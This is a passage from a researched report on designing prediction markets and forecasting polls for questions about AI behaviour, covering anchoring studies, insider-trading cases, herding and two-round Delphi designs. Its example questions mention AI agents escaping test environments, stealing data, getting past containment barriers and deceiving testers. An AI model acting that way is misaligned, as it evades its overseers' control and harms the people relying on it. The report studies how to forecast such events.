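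The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. Only recent volume has a *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result for total volume could easily be chance. Rasooly and Rozzi correctly predicted the direction of every difference, but they did not assign these features at random, so busy markets may resist for some other reason. Even the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, showed a gap of about 6 points after a week.

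The effect persisted when traders had real money at stake. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that paid out in a currency redeemable for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices up or down by 4 points. The 8-point gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank to 4.6 points after six days. It shrank faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

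These results show that an arbitrary push can still affect a price two months later, but not that anyone was anchored, because nobody asked the traders what they believed. In Rasooly and Rozzi's own simulations, a push can persist even when beliefs do not change. They simulated 11 traders with fixed beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each with 100 units of money, who learned nothing from the price. Only 40% of a 5-point push faded, because cautious traders with limited funds did not find it worth undoing the rest. With 61 traders, 82% faded. When the 11 traders moved their beliefs 40% of the way to the price, 33% faded, and when they adopted the price completely, none did. The 44% fade observed on Manifold after 60 days is therefore close to what the 11-trader market produced with no change in beliefs. The simulated traders are only illustrative, so this is not evidence that beliefs on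 Manifold stayed fixed.

An older racetrack experiment comes closer to isolating beliefs. The economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. Cancelling removed his money from the pool, so any remaining effect had to come from other bettors' reactions. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. They suggest that racing bettors may broadly agree on what a horse's price should be, since races happen repeatedly. Traders have much less evidence when they price the chance that an agent will do something no agent has done before.

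Moving an existing price also differs from setting an opening one. The markets in the main experiment were at least a week old and had at least ten traders, so a newcomer had some reason to trust the price. A sudden bet might also have come from someone with news. A default opening price of 50% carries no such information. Sensible traders would give it less weight than they gave Rasooly and Rozzi's bets, but anchored traders might not. Of the 817 markets, 103 concerned artificial intelligence, more than any other topic, but their results are not reported separately. Most questions about how AI systems behave have few traders and no counterpart on another site, and such markets were the slowest to recover in this experiment.

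### What happens to a default of 50%

Manifold's default opening price of 50% gives some indirect evidence about the effect of opening prices. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reconstructed the prices of 6,272 resolved markets about events outside their creators' lives, such as elections and technology releases. Nine in ten opened at 50%, and 42% resolved Yes. During the first day, human traders other than the creator moved the price an average of 4.5 points towards No. The events happened 0.9 points less often than the final prices implied. Markets that open at an uninformative 50% can therefore end up well calibrated, at least when they attract about as many traders as these did (a median of 12).

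Traders did much worse on 6,150 markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. When the question named something the person might want, observers moved the price only 0.8 points towards No on the first day, although 44% of these markets resolved Yes. A week before closing, markets of this kind priced at 50% resolved Yes 39% of the time, compared with 48% for outside events.

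In markets where the person never traded, observers pushed the price up by 0.7 points, away from the 38% of such markets that resolved Yes. Anchoring on the 50% opening price could explain why the price barely moved, but not why it rose. Chen and colleagues also did not control the opening prices, so they could not compare the same question at two different ones.

The comparison is still useful for AI questions. People watching a stranger write a thesis know the goal but little about the writer's habits or progress. Outsiders who bet on whether a company's agent will break out of its test environment are in a similar position because the company holds the logs.

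### Numbers that people know to be arbitrary

Anchoring got its name from experiments on individual judgement. In the best-known one, published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The number markedly affected the estimates, although everyone had watched the wheel produce it.

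Later attempts with prices have given less clear results. In Amsterdam, 316 people, most of them economics students, rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90. Each said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty. Those who rolled a price in the upper half asked for €6.07 on average, and those who rolled one in the lower half asked for €5.79. The 5% difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.19), and a sample this large would almost certainly have revealed an effect of the size the experimenters had planned for.

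The participants then traded the wine in groups of two or eight, seeing one another's offers as they came in, and stated their lowest price again. The average distance between a person's valuation and their group's mean fell from €2.06 to €1.64, and people in groups of eight stuck less closely to their first valuations than people in pairs did. Participants had ignored the die but learned from one another, as someone who uses prices sensibly would. Because the die had no measurable effect on the first valuations, the experiment could not show whether a market removes anchoring.

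The experimenters also compared 19 papers on anchoring and valuations, including their own. Numbers that people could take as a hint about the price moved their valuations, more so for unfamiliar goods than for familiar ones. Plainly meaningless numbers had no effect on average, but only two of the 19 papers used them, so this is weak evidence that such numbers are harmless.

The wine result applies only partly to AI questions. People know roughly what they would pay for wine, and no fact can prove them wrong. Everyday experience doesn't help them estimate the chance that an agent will steal data, and someone who has never thought about it may rely on whatever number they see. In that respect, the question about African countries is more like AI questions than the wine one is.

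A trading experiment in Frankfurt was closer to an exchange. Groups of up to ten people traded a share over ten periods. The share paid or cost 5 units each period with equal probability, and the experimenters bought it back for 50 at the end, so it was worth 50 throughout. The experimenters varied the number at which the price chart started before anyone had traded. In the first period, the chart also jumped back to that number after each trade. In the five sessions that started at 90, the average price in the first period was 87.4, and in four of them the price then drifted down towards 50. In four of the five sessions that started at 10, the average price in the first period was between 24.6 and 43.7, and in all four the price later rose above 50.

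A number on a chart was apparently enough to move prices far from a value that everyone could work out. Traders may have paid 87 for the share without believing it was worth that much, since a trader who expects others to pay 90 can buy at 87 and plan to sell. Traders can do the same on an exchange where people sell before resolution, but one who intends to hold a contract until the ruling has no reason to pay more than she thinks it is worth.

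In other asset markets, prices can differ from what traders believe. *Behavioural Effects and Market Dynamics in Field and Laboratory Experimental Asset Markets* combines a field experiment with a laboratory version and measures participants' beliefs before and after trading. It reports that a price emerged early from their initial beliefs and then hardly changed. The market remained mispriced even though half of the participants realised that the price was too high, so the price did not represent a shared opinion.

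### Numbers that may be worth following

In everyday life, the numbers people see before making a forecast are usually relevant to it. In 2018, 549 players of a mobile game called Play the Future made about 13,000 predictions on 62 questions about things like temperatures, share prices and flight times. Everyone saw one hint, and players who unlocked a second received either a low or a high figure at random, such as the lowest or highest value in some past period.

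The two groups' predictions differed on all 42 standard questions, and on 41 of them the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. To measure how strongly the hints influenced predictions, the experimenters divided the gap between the groups' median predictions by the gap between the hints. This ratio averaged 0.61. At that ratio, if one group saw 10°C and the other saw 20°C, their median predictions would be about 6 degrees apart. Frequent players were no less susceptible than casual ones, and players' earlier accuracy made no significant difference.

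The figure of 0.61 is an upper limit on anchoring, because the hints on those questions were true, and someone who knows only last month's highest temperature has good reason to predict a warmer day than someone who knows only the lowest. On 12 further questions, the hint was an invented figure that the game presented as its own team's prediction, and the pull was even stronger. Players could not have known that the figure was invented, so they may have been sensibly trusting a supposed expert. The result still suggests that an organiser who labels an opening price "our experts' estimate" will move beliefs further than one who only displays the same number. The players made numerical forecasts and could not trade, so the experiment does not show how much of the pull would survive in a market.

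Olson, Twardy and colleagues (2014), in *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring*, studied traders on DAGGRE, a market that forecast events of interest to the US intelligence community. They randomly assigned half of about 2,550 registered users to give a lowest, highest and best estimate before they could see the market's price or trade. These users' first trades were still closer to the market price than their private estimates had been, and did not differ significantly from those of users who had seen the price from the start.

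Olson and colleagues argue that following the price is not a bias, because it did not make the forecasts less accurate. The first trades scored slightly better than the private estimates, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is a fair defence of following a price that other forecasters have already shaped, but a weaker one of following an opening price, which may reflect one organiser's guess or a website's default. Trades are also an imperfect record of belief. A cautious trader may stop before the price reaches her own estimate, which would look as if the market price had influenced her belief.

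### How the list of answers shifts the price

People can start from an arbitrary number even when nobody has shown them one. When they divide 100% among *n* listed outcomes, they tend to set each probability too close to an equal share, 1/*n*. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

The way a question divides its answers could change a forecast. Suppose a question asks when an AI agent will first file a lawsuit without human help. If the only answers are "this year" and "not this year", splitting the probability equally gives this year 50%. If the answers are January to April, May to August, September to December and not this year, an equal split gives this year 75%. Suppose Ben would say 20% after careful thought, but gives the equal split a quarter of the weight. He would then give the same event 27.5% on the first version and about 34% on the second, after adding up the three periods.

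Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for this error in market prices in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*. They ran a two-hour laboratory experiment and a field experiment over several weeks on basketball and World Cup football, and examined existing markets on economic statistics and horse races. Prices showed the pattern in all four settings. The racing data covered 6.3 million starts from 1992 to 2001, and Caltech, where Camerer works, says bettors gave long shots better odds when fewer horses were running.

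A horse has a better chance against fewer rivals, so the racing data are evidence of bias only if the bets shifted more than the results did. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that some specialised theory might explain any one of their four results, but argue that no alternative explains them all. Recent work on individuals supports the psychology behind the bias. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the original experiments with 603 Americans online and replicated most of the findings, with weaker effects.

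The list of answers can also carry information. If an organiser names three companies, readers may reasonably infer that all three are serious contenders. Calendar periods carry hardly any information, because an organiser could have divided the year differently without knowing anything new. People fall back on equal shares when they have no base rate, so questions about AI behaviour seem particularly sensitive to how the answers are divided. Many markets also open every answer at the same price, which gives people a visible number that pulls them further towards equal shares. An organiser can check for the problem by asking one group a yes-or-no question about "this year" and another group the same question with the year split into periods. The second group's prices for those periods should add up to the first group's price for "yes".

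### When profit-seeking traders remove the error

Economists object that anyone who notices such an error can profit by correcting it. A few traders who are right and have enough money can correct the price, even if the others are wrong.

How well this works depends on the size of the error. In one example, a market uses the logarithmic rule with *b* = 100, the true chance is 10%, and Ana is the only trader the opening price has not anchored.

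| Price that the others leave | Cost to Ana of moving it to 10% | Profit she expects | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $138.63 | $22.63 | 16% |
| 18% | $58.78 | $2.50 | 4% |
| 12% | $18.23 | $0.20 | 1% |

If the question takes a year to resolve, few people would tie up $58.78 to make $2.50, with a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole stake. Fees could wipe out the gain. Traders seeking profit therefore correct large errors but tend to leave small ones, and mild anchoring would produce an error of only a few points. The pushes that survived on Manifold were also that size. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that much larger pushes would look less credible and fade more completely, but they have not tested this.

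Ana must also know that the price is wrong. On a leaderboard question, she can check public scores and another exchange's odds, so an arbitrary opening price probably won't last. On a question about undisclosed behaviour, the people who know are often the developer's employees, and the organiser may have barred them from trading. The self-prediction markets give some idea of what happens when so few people have the relevant knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' data, the people whose futures were being predicted accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. Almost half of that 38% came in the final day.

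Even professional traders don't always correct an error they share, because if everyone makes the same mistake, nobody sees an opportunity to profit from it. Sonnemann and colleagues examined markets on economic statistics in which well-informed traders at large financial institutions took part, and how the possible outcomes were divided still affected prices.

### An experiment with twin markets

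No published experiment appears to have opened questions about AI at randomly chosen prices and then measured what traders believed. A researcher could do this by running each question twice, opening one copy at 10% and the other at 40%.

The organiser would recruit a closed group and write questions that resolve within six months, such as whether a named company will report that one of its agents left its test environment. Each question would go through the same steps.

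1. Everyone gives a private probability before seeing any price. A proper scoring rule pays for accuracy, and nobody else sees the answers.
2. The organiser randomly divides the participants between the twins, drawing new groups for every question. Nobody can see or trade in the other copy.
3. For a random half of the questions, participants watch the organiser toss a coin to decide which group gets 10% and which gets 40%. For the other half, they simply see the opening price.
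4. Everyone gives a second private probability before anyone trades.
5. Both groups trade for two weeks with equal budgets. Some pairs of twins, chosen at random, use a smaller *b*, so that the same money moves the price further.
6. Everyone gives a final private probability.

The poll before trading is the most important because neither other people's trades nor the amount of money in the market can affect it. Suppose both groups average 15% in the first poll. Without the coin toss, they move to 13% and 21% after seeing their opening prices, a gap of 8 points. With it, they move to 14% and 17%, a gap of 3 points. Participants who saw the toss had no reason to treat the price as evidence, so those 3 points are anchoring. The other 5 come from people who thought the price might be evidence.

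In the trading stage, a lack of money can keep the twins' prices apart even when everyone believes the same thing. If everyone believes 10% and each group bets at most $50, the twins end at least 14 points apart when *b* is 100, at 10% and 24%. When *b* is 20, $27.73 is enough to close the gap, but cautious traders might still stop early. The organiser should therefore never infer beliefs from the price gap alone, even with a small *b*.

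Twins need fewer questions than separate markets. Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that they needed 849 markets for a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point difference after a week, because prices on unrelated questions move for different reasons. The same news affects both twins, so most of that variation cancels out. If the difference between the two groups' average beliefs typically varied by 10 points from one question to the next, about 90 questions with the coin toss would give an 80% chance of detecting 3 points of anchoring, and about 30 would give the same chance of detecting 5 points.

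The first poll could distort the result, since people who have just written down 10% may feel bound to repeat it. The organiser can let a random third of participants skip the poll and see whether the opening price affects them more. Polling also reduces participation. In the DAGGRE experiment, one group had to give estimates before trading. In that group, 412 people gave an estimate on at least one question that later resolved, but only 80 of them went on to trade, while the ordinary group had 145 traders. Paying people to complete every stage would help.

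Participants may also look up other forecasts, so the questions should have no close counterpart on Metaculus or an exchange. The prices should stay private until the experiment ends, because a journalist who found one of the twin markets could easily quote a randomly assigned price as the opinion of a crowd.

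## Deciding what participants see of each other

Sealed polls collect independent opinions, while open markets let people learn from one another. An organiser who wants some of both has to decide whether to show names beside bets and forecasts, and when to reveal the crowd's probability. Showing names mostly affects who takes part and what they are willing to say, and seeing the crowd's probability affects how much of their own evidence people put into a forecast.

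### Anonymous and pseudonymous accounts

An anonymous forecast has no name attached, and nobody can link it to the same person's other forecasts. A pseudonymous forecast appears under an invented name used across questions, so readers can check the forecaster's record without knowing the forecaster's identity. Most forecasting accounts are pseudonymous in public, and venue operators differ in how much they know about the account holders.

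| Venue | What the public sees | What the operator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's international platform | Each trade, under a username or the address of a blockchain wallet | The wallet's history and whatever details the user has supplied |
| Kalshi | Prices and trades without names | The customer's legal name |
| Manifold | Each bet and comment, under a username | The login behind the username |
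| Metaculus | Usernames, rankings, comments and the combined forecast | Each member's own forecasts and email address |

According to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), Kalshi's enforcement staff check customers' names against federal lists of salaried campaign workers, who may not trade on elections. They also search social media and employment records for links between a suspicious bettor and the event. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it opened more than that in the first three months of 2026. Nobody publishes a comparable list of the people who test agents at AI companies, so for AI contracts the staff would have to rely mainly on what employees say about themselves online.

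### Reasons to hide names

Suppose a company runs an internal market on whether its next agent will break out of its test environment. Ana, an engineer, thinks the chance is 40%, but her manager has already promised customers a release in June. If colleagues can see her bets, she may stay out or bet the way her manager would like. The price is then reassuring because the people with the worst news hid their views. Outside companies, the pressure comes from peers. A researcher known for doubting AI progress may not want to be seen giving a dramatic milestone an 80% chance.

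Removing names may not keep traders anonymous in a small group. If only three people have read the test logs and the price jumps an hour after a failed test, everyone can guess who traded. The organiser can make guessing harder by updating the displayed price once a day and hiding the size of individual bets. Written reasons can also reveal who wrote them, for example by mentioning a log file that only one person opens.

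### Reasons to show them

When nobody checks identities, one person can open several accounts, and the damage depends on how the site calculates its probability. On an exchange, splitting $100 among five accounts moves the price no further than betting it all from one, but it makes the number of traders look larger and can get around a limit on bet size. On a site that takes a median, each extra account adds another forecast, so on a question with few recent forecasts, one person could supply enough of them to set the result.

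Duplicate accounts also make it safer to gamble for prizes. Ben could enter a tournament with two accounts and answer a set of closely related questions with 95% from one and 5% from the other. One account will probably score very well, and he loses nothing from the other's negative total.

A forecaster without a lasting name has no reputation to lose and can't easily be asked to explain a strange forecast. A pseudonym partly solves this because readers can see its past mistakes. But a forecaster with a poor record can abandon the pseudonym and start again, so readers may see only the successful accounts.

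Small markets usually work best when participants see only each other's pseudonyms and one administrator knows their legal names. The administrator can then remove duplicates and exclude people who could bring about the event. Participants have to trust the administrator, so an internal market should give that job to someone outside their chain of command.

### Insider cases at AI companies

By March 2026 OpenAI had explicitly banned its employees from using confidential information to bet on sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, and had fired a worker who broke the rule. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) doesn't identify the worker or the bets, so the case doesn't show that anyone has traded on undisclosed AI behaviour. Semafor contacted more than 100 businesses, including law firms and banks, and found that few had explicit rules on prediction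 markets.

In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege, but have not proven, that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, under the name "AlphaRaccoon", by betting on Google's list of the most searched people of 2025 before Google published it. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* reports that he allegedly traded in more than 20 contracts and predicted nearly all of them correctly.

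The complaint alleges that Spagnuolo first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when Google's internal figures showed the singer D4vd ahead (Associated Press, *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, 2026). *NY federal prosecutors charge Google engineer with making roughly $1.2 million* (Scannell, 2026) lists alleged stakes including $613,000 against Pope Leo being the most searched person, just over $500,000 against Donald Trump, and $5 on D4vd taking first place, at a price slightly above zero.

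The pseudonym hid the account owner's name but not the trades. In March, Semafor reported that somebody who knew the numbers appeared to have bet on them. The public learned the alleged owner's name only in May, after the FBI had traced the account's cryptocurrency payments. Polymarket says that it cooperated with the authorities and that blockchain trading leaves traces. The risk of being traced may deter insiders, but tracing can identify them only after they have traded, and only if investigators have reason to look into the payments.

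Google told the Associated Press that the engineer had found the material with a tool available to all employees. If so, every employee was a possible insider. An AI company that keeps incident reports on a widely shared internal site would have the same difficulty deciding whom to bar from a market.

In September Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. According to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Polymarket, la difesa dell'ingegnere Google*, they argue that his contracts were bets and not "swaps", the class of financial contract that the federal rules cover. They also argue that US courts have no jurisdiction over a foreigner who traded from Zurich. The report says the defence doesn't deny that he used internal data. This is not an admission, because a motion to dismiss usually argues that the charges would fail even if the alleged facts were true.

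A ruling against another defendant suggests how the first argument may fare. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, has pleaded not guilty to charges that he used classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that a judge in the same federal district refused to dismiss his case on 26 October. The judge held that US commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information, and left it to trial to decide, on the facts, whether the contracts were swaps. Van Dyke allegedly opened his account eight days before the capture, so other traders would have had no earlier record to judge.

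### Whether insiders improve the price

Someone who has read a company's logs knows more about its agents than outsiders do. If that person trades on what they know, the price moves towards the truth, and everyone who sees it learns something the company had not disclosed. A Semafor columnist acknowledges that exchanges have a commercial reason to tolerate such trading, since broadcasters will stop showing their odds if they are often wrong. But she expects exchanges to act against insiders, because ordinary users leave a market they think is rigged and large trading firms won't offer prices to people who already know the answer.

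A model that the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985 shows how the second effect can undo the first. Suppose public information puts a contract at 50%. Insiders who know the answer place a share *α* of the orders, and everyone else buys or sells with equal probability. A buy order is then more likely when the answer is Yes, so a market maker who wants to break even has to charge for that possibility:

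lowest selling price = (1 + *α*)/2, highest buying price = (1 − *α*)/2

| Orders from insiders | Orders from others | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 45 cents | 55 cents |
| 10 | 45 | 41 cents | 59 cents |
| 10 | 10 | 25 cents | 75 cents |
| 10 | 0 | Nothing | $1 |

Ordinary traders pay for the insiders' profits through the gap between buying and selling prices. As the gap widens, more ordinary traders leave, which raises the insiders' share of trading and widens the gap again. If they all leave, the insiders have nobody to trade with and the price never reflects their information. A few insiders can therefore make a busy market more accurate, but the same number could shut down a thinly traded one, and most contracts on AI behaviour are thinly traded.

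Insiders also have a reason to trade quietly, since they profit only while the price is wrong. If the allegations about Google are true, somebody who knew that D4vd was leading put $5 on him to finish first, a bet so small that someone watching the price would learn almost nothing from it.

The strongest argument for admitting insiders to markets on AI conduct is that nobody else has the evidence. But a public market pays them to break a duty to their employer, who may let fewer staff see incident reports in response, which would make safety work harder. An internal market with an automated market maker avoids much of this conflict because the company owns the information, can permit its use and pays for it.

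### AI agents with their own accounts

Software now runs some of the accounts in forecasting crowds. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes systems that direct a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude through a long research process before it gives a probability. The post reports one founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Independent contests also show that such systems forecast well. In a recent Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, an AI system from the company Preseen came third, behind two humans.

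Accurate agents should improve a price. They also make it harder to treat the price as the opinion of many people. A crowd is useful because its members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when someone averages their forecasts. If each pair of forecasters has errors with correlation *ρ*, and all are equally accurate, then *N* of them are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred people are worth about nine. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred agents are worth about two. Both correlations are assumptions, but agents built on the same few models and reading the same web pages could easily have the higher one.

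In the post's example, the two systems gave similar probabilities that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, 7% from FutureSearch's and 8.8% from Preseen's. A human superforecaster estimated 5–10%, so both systems may have been right. But if no person has also researched a question, readers could take the systems' agreement as confirmation when both have made the same mistake. A forecast about whether a developer's model will deceive its testers has an additional weakness if the forecasting agent runs on that model, because the agent may share the model's blind spots.

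Agents can also copy one another without anyone intending it. If an agent finds a market's price through a web search and uses it as evidence, its bet partly repeats that price. Ten agents that do this will appear to have confirmed a number that came from one early trade.

On an exchange, the agent with the most money and the fastest research may set the price almost alone. Counting accounts won't reveal this, since one owner can run hundreds of them, as Moltbook showed. An organiser can ask owners to register their agents and name the underlying model, then publish one median for people and another for agents. Metaculus already keeps the human forecast separate by leaving bots out of the community prediction by default.

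### How the order of forecasts affects the crowd

When participants can see the crowd's probability from the start, the people who answer first influence everyone after them. This can happen even when the organiser has not suggested an opening price.

Suppose five people privately believe that the chance of an agent stealing data is 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%, an average of 20%. The site displays the average of the forecasts so far, and each newcomer submits a forecast halfway between their private belief and the displayed average.

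| Order of arrival | Forecasts they give | Final average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest belief first | 40%, 30%, 27.5%, 21%, 20% | 28% | 20 points |
| Lowest belief first | 10%, 10%, 15%, 16%, 26% | 15% | 16 points |

The same five people produce 28% or 15%, depending on who saw the question first. In both cases they appear to agree more than they did in private, when their beliefs were 30 points apart. It may be reasonable for each of them to move towards the number, since the others may know something, but the average then counts the first person's evidence several times.

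An exchange has to show the crowd's probability, because traders need to know the price. This lets anyone who thinks the early traders were wrong bet against them, so mistakes are corrected quickly. Forecasting sites can hide the probability, and they have a stronger reason to, because their scoring can reward people for copying it.

### Why copying earns a good score

Someone who agrees with the visible crowd probability can earn points on a scoring site by entering it as their own forecast, but on an exchange they have no profitable trade to make.

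Suppose five members give 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 20%. Cara, who knows nothing about the question, copies a figure. Her Peer score, which compares her logarithmic score with the others' average, depends on which figure she copies.

| Figure Cara copies | Her Peer score if the answer is Yes | Her Peer score if it is No |
|---|---|---|
| The average, 62% | +12 | +24 |
| The median, 70% | +24 | About 0 |

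Under a logarithmic score, a participant who copies the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, whether the answer turns out to be Yes or No. This is because the logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as high as the average of the logarithms. A median has no such guarantee, but it usually beats most of the forecasts behind it. Metaculus accordingly warns that members could get decent scores just by copying the community prediction at all times.

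Copying harms the crowd forecast more than the leaderboard. Suppose five more people copy the 70% median, bringing the total to ten forecasts. After some news, the three original members who had said 90%, 80% and 70% all drop to 20%. An ordinary median would have fallen to 20% without the copies, but with them it falls only to 60%. A reader would conclude that most of the ten people had seen the news and thought it unimportant. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this delay but doesn't remove it.

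Because trades on Polymarket are public, traders can also find a pseudonymous account with a good record and copy its bets. This spreads information faster if the account belongs to an insider, but if its owner was merely lucky, it makes one person's guess look like a widely shared view.

### The hidden period at Metaculus

Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens. Its FAQ says this keeps the first forecasts from biasing later ones. Many tournament questions have a longer hidden period, which also prevents copying while it lasts.

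Members need a reason to forecast while the community prediction is hidden instead of waiting to see it. Metaculus can encourage this through coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which a member had a forecast standing. If the hidden period counts for half of coverage, anyone who waits until it ends can reach at most 50%, however short the period was. The spot score also encourages early forecasts. It normally counts only the forecast standing when Metaculus reveals the community prediction, so copying that prediction afterwards doesn't improve the score.

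Metaculus' ordinary scores cover the question's whole lifetime, so members can still improve their scores by copying the crowd's forecast after it is revealed. Its staff have acknowledged that hidden periods only partly solve the problem and have considered a leaderboard based solely on each member's last forecast before the reveal. This would reward judgement over diligence in following the news, but give members less reason to update their forecasts.

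Hiding the crowd's number also has drawbacks. If a company discloses an incident in the morning, readers may want a probability that afternoon, when a new question would still be showing nothing. Members can also look up an exchange's price on the same event, even while the crowd's number is hidden. Once the number is visible, members revise their forecasts, and because Metaculus uses only each person's latest one, the independent forecasts gradually drop out of the median. An organiser who values them should save a copy when the number is revealed.

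### What experiments found about seeing other people's estimates

The best-known evidence for hiding the crowd's estimate is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), a Zurich study by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues. They asked 144 students factual questions about geography and crime, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. Each student estimated every answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, some students saw none of the others' answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw every individual answer.

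When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became more similar, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate. The truth often ended up near the edge of the narrower range of answers or outside it. The students also became more confident, so someone consulting such a group could mistake its agreement and confidence for signs of knowledge.

Later work showed that the outcome depends on who influences whom. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, placed 1,360 people in groups and let them revise numerical estimates after seeing the average answer of those they were connected to. When everyone had the same number of connections, estimates converged and the group's average became more accurate, because people further from the truth tended to revise more. When one person was connected to everyone,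 the group's estimates moved towards that person's, whether or not this made them more accurate.

The two studies can be reconciled, because seeing others' answers helps if the people who know least change their answers most. A forecasting site can't rely on this for questions about AI behaviour, where confident people may resist changing their forecasts without having better evidence. A famous researcher's comment at the top of a question could also influence forecasters much as the central person influenced participants in the experiment.

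Both experiments used questions that already had answers, whereas *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) studied real forecasts on Estimize, a site where people predict companies' earnings. Users who looked at more of the earlier forecasts relied less on their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the combined forecast became less accurate. Experiments in which the site withheld earlier forecasts confirmed that independent forecasts produced a better consensus. Estimize then began hiding earlier forecasts from users until they had made their own.

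This is the same conflict as in Cara's case, where she improves her own score by using the crowd's number but the crowd learns nothing from her. The Estimize result is probably the most useful of the three for an organiser, because people forecasting company earnings, like those forecasting AI behaviour, may hold scattered pieces of private information.

### How much herding there is at Metaculus

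In older data on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, forecasts stayed about as spread out as more people joined. The middle half spanned about 22 percentage points when a question had four forecasters and about 21 when it had 32. If members had increasingly copied the median, that range should have narrowed. The median also kept moving, by an average of 7 points as the number of forecasters doubled from 16 to 32.

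This is good evidence against herding that increases as the crowd grows, but weaker evidence against copying in general. If one member in five copied the median at every stage, the span would be narrower than the members' real disagreement but would not shrink over time. Members also seem to choose the exact median more often than a preference for multiples of five would explain. Some of them may be copying it, or may have reached a popular answer on their own. Distinguishing the two would require each person's forecasts from before and after they saw the median, which a two-round design records.

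### Two rounds for a small market

Participants can first give sealed answers, then see each other's answers and revise their own. This preserves their independent opinions and still lets them learn from each other. The RAND Corporation developed this method, known as Delphi, in the 1950s. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a public site where members share their reasoning so that others can challenge it. A sealed first round adds a record of what participants thought before such an exchange.

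Suppose an organiser recruits eight people to forecast whether a company will report, by the end of June, that one of its agents left its test environment. An eleven-day schedule could work as follows.

| Day | What participants do | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Send the administrator a probability and a few sentences of reasons | The question, its rules and the public evidence |
| 6 | Read the first round | Every forecast and reason, without names, and the median |
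| 7–9 | Question one another under pseudonyms | The discussion |
| 10 | Send a second probability, with a note on what changed it | Nobody else's second forecast |
| 11 | Receive the result | Both medians, both sets of forecasts and the number of people in each |

In the first round they might say 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 60%, for a median of 9%. The person who said 60% explains that a published report on the previous version describes an agent getting past two of the three barriers. Most of the others had missed the report. In the second round they say 8%, 10%, 10%, 12%, 16%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and the median rises to 14%.

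The organiser should publish both figures, "9% before discussion, 14% after", and give the report on the barriers as the reason for the change. If all eight participants had moved to between 7% and 12% and nobody had cited new evidence, the range would probably have narrowed because they copied each other. The first round would then be the better guide to how much they disagree.

Both rounds should count equally towards payment, under a logarithmic or other proper scoring rule. If only the second counted, people could send in a careless first forecast and wait for the others' work. The organiser should avoid scoring participants against one another, since this would reward Ana for misleading the group in the first round. Under the logarithmic rule alone, saying 40% when she believes 10% lowers her expected score by 0.23 points, and other people's mistakes do not raise it.

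With enough questions, the organiser can test whether the probabilities or the reasons are changing people's minds by circulating only the reasons on day 6 for a random half of the questions. If forecasts converge much more when the probabilities are visible, without becoming more accurate, future rounds should leave the probabilities out. The comparison should include only people who completed both rounds, since the median could otherwise shift just because doubtful participants dropped out.

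When important evidence arrives later, such as an incident report or a new model, the organiser can run both rounds again and keep the new forecasts beside the old ones. AI agents can follow the same schedule, with their own median for each round. They should make their first forecasts without access to the participants' answers or any market's price, or those forecasts won't be independent.

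## Turning a price into a probability

A contract's price balances the bets on the two sides, and very different sets of beliefs can produce the same balance. A 20-cent price therefore doesn't establish that traders, taken together, believe the chance is 20%, although people who quote it as a 20% chance often mean this.

### What a price of 20 cents shows

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005; published in *Economics Letters* in 2006), Manski worked out how much can be inferred from a price in a simple case. His traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit. Each spends their whole budget on Yes if they think the chance is above the price, or on No if they think it is below.

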